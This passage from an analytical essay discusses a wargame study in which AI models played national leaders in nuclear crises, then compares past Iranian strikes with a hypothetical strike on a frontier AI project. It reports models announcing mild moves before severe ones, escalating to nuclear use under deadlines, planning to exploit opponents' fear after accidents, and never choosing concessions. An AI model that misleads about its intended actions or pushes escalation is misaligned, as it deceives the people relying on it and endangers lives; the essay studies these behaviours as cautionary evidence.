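The figures exaggerate how misleading a mild announcement was, because they group moves by what Claude did rather than by what it had announced. Moves that went further than announced are therefore concentrated in the severe group. Suppose a model with similar habits makes 90 mild moves and 10 severe ones, and announces about 78 of the mild moves and at most six of the severe ones as mild. In that worst case, about 7% of its mild announcements would precede a severe move, which would still fail the 5% standard.

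Deadlines changed the results more than anything else Payne reports. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no time limit, mostly because it held back. With a deadline, it won six of eight. Its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on an escalation scale where 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. Its opponents kept predicting restraint from its earlier behavior. An AI race could also act as a deadline if a government believes it will be too late to act once its rival finishes. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario.

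In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a set of nuclear strikes it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". The accident rule turned this into full nuclear war, and Gemini could not have known that GPT-5.2 had intended a limited strike. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Some models planned to exploit the fear their accidents had caused. A state with limited aims would want its adviser to recommend the opposite.

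No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest move was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. The models sometimes reduced their violence, so they were capable of something like a measured reply. But a model that never recommends giving anything up would be of little help as an adviser to a government trying to end an exchange.

The setup may have encouraged some of this. Every game had a winner, the instructions gave the leaders personalities, and no real people suffered for a wrong move. The models also played leaders rather than advisers whom a skeptical president could overrule. Newer systems have since replaced all three models. The experiment is still a good reason to be wary of letting similar systems interpret an attacker's restraint, particularly under a deadline.

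### How an AI crisis differs from the Iranian cases

A strike on an AI project might kill fewer people than Iran's missiles could have, which would help the attacker show that its aims were limited. On most of the other points in the table, the attacker would be in a worse position to show this than Iran was.

| | Ain al-Asad, 2020 | Iran and Israel, 2024 | Al Udeid, 2025 | Strike on a frontier AI project |
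|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Avenge Soleimani | Answer earlier attacks | Answer the American bombing | Prevent a future capability |
| **Casualties** | No Americans killed; 110 brain injuries; 176 dead on Flight 752 | Two reported deaths from Iran's October attack; at least five from Israel's | None | Possibly none from sabotage; many if the attacker targets researchers |
| **Visibility of damage** | Craters visible at once; injuries recognized over days | Partly hidden by denials, then visible in satellite images | One destroyed dome, confirmed 18 days later | Ruined buildings visible; lost training and hidden code may not be |
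| **Channel** | Iraq before the strike, Switzerland after it | Switzerland, regional governments and other go-betweens | Diplomatic notice, then Qatar | For the US and China, an incident channel with no published thresholds |
| **Stakes** | Whether one killing would lead to war | Whether two regional rivals would go to war | Whether a war already under way would widen | Possibly lasting dominance, if either side believes the race is decisive |
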